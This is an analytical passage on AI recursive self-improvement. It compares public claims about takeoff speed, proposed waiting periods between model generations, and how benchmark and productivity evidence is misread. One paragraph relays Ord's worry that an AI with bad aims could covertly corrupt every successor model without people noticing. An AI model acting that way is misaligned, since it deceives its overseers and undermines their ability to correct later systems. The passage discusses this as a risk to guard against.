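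Their mechanism depends mostly on the number of researchers. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. They admit that better chips have long helped to design better chips without causing an intelligence explosion. They argue that this time might be different because AI replaces people in a growing share of the work, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of it.

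They also discuss a possible shortage of data. Text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answers, but in biology, checking them may require a slow and expensive experiment.

The paper separates the claims when it discusses consequences. AI systems might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains remain slow. However, AI could speed up threats more than defences. It might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while someone would have to give each person the vaccine.

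| Statement | Superhuman intelligence | Self-improvement | Explosive speed | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Close, stated flatly | Under way in an early form | Raised as an "if"; the curve so far is smooth | Not claimed |
| Kaplan, December 2025 | Possible, soon after human-level AI | Could begin between 2027 and 2030 | Possible | Claimed for what follows |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Not needed for his main argument | Starting to happen | Progress already much faster; could outrun control | Not claimed |
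| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | A likely result if an explosion happens | Well under way, but incomplete | Possible, on preliminary evidence | Impacts uncertain, but people can prepare |

### A speed limit on the loop

In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws that would set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", among other measures (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. According to The Straits Times, he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might soon be able to. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic would start with 14 days.

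A waiting period lengthens the generation time, the quantity that matters most in Ord's analysis. Training a leading model already takes about three months. If training takes 91 days and nothing else causes delay, a 14-day wait stretches each generation to 105 days and slows the loop by about 13%. A 90-day wait would cut the loop's speed roughly in half. Both figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

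In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) scathingly compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 90 days would total about a year and a half.

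The dispute is about how much time people need, but time is not the main factor in some dangers. Ord lists several reasons to worry about self-improvement, not all of which depend on an explosion. One is that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every later AI. It could do this while progress was slow and people were still doing most of the work, as long as they didn't notice. A waiting period would therefore help only if people used it to check for this kind of corruption.

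Another of his reasons is that each release would improve more on the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. That requires faster progress, but a single lasting speedup would be enough. If research ran steadily at twice the old speed and companies released models as often as before, each new model would bring twice the usual change. A company three months ahead of a rival would have a lead worth six months at the old pace.

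### Evidence for one claim, used for another

Public arguments about takeoff often mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might come to develop its own successors, citing public benchmarks and internal data. Anthropic wrote of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", but the business magazine Outlook Business ran the headline *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

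The article supports its warning partly with scores on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. Scores rose from 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. This is some evidence that AI can help with research, since reproducing known results is useful there. It is not evidence of a loop, because it doesn't show that any agent's work went into a better agent. To show that, someone has to trace a contribution from the model that made it to the model that benefited, as Google DeepMind did when it measured the 1% saving in Gemini's training time.

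People also treat automated coding as evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Outlook Business reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and Anthropic presented its data as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development. It probably was, to some extent, but METR's figure a few months later was a little under two times. The two numbers come from different measurements, and the gap between them is about what we would expect if writing code had been only one of several things limiting the pace of the work.

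A twofold gain need not lead to a threefold one either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets, which made many people faster at their jobs but didn't keep making them faster. A single measurement can't distinguish these views. If METR repeated its study with each new generation of models, a figure that rose from 2 to 3 to 5 would favour the first view, and one that stayed near 2 would favour the second.

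The opposite mistake is to treat doubt about an explosion as doubt about superhuman AI. The five reasons in Thorstad's paper are directed at arguments that machines will surpass human intelligence through accelerating growth. A publicity notice for the paper, ExpertFile's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024), leaves out the growth and describes them as directed at arguments "that computer intelligence will surpass that of humans". The notice also suggests that people should worry about more immediate problems, such as deepfakes and election interference. That advice might be sound for other reasons, but it doesn't follow from slow growth. Even if machines took forty years to overtake people, people would still need to know how to control them.
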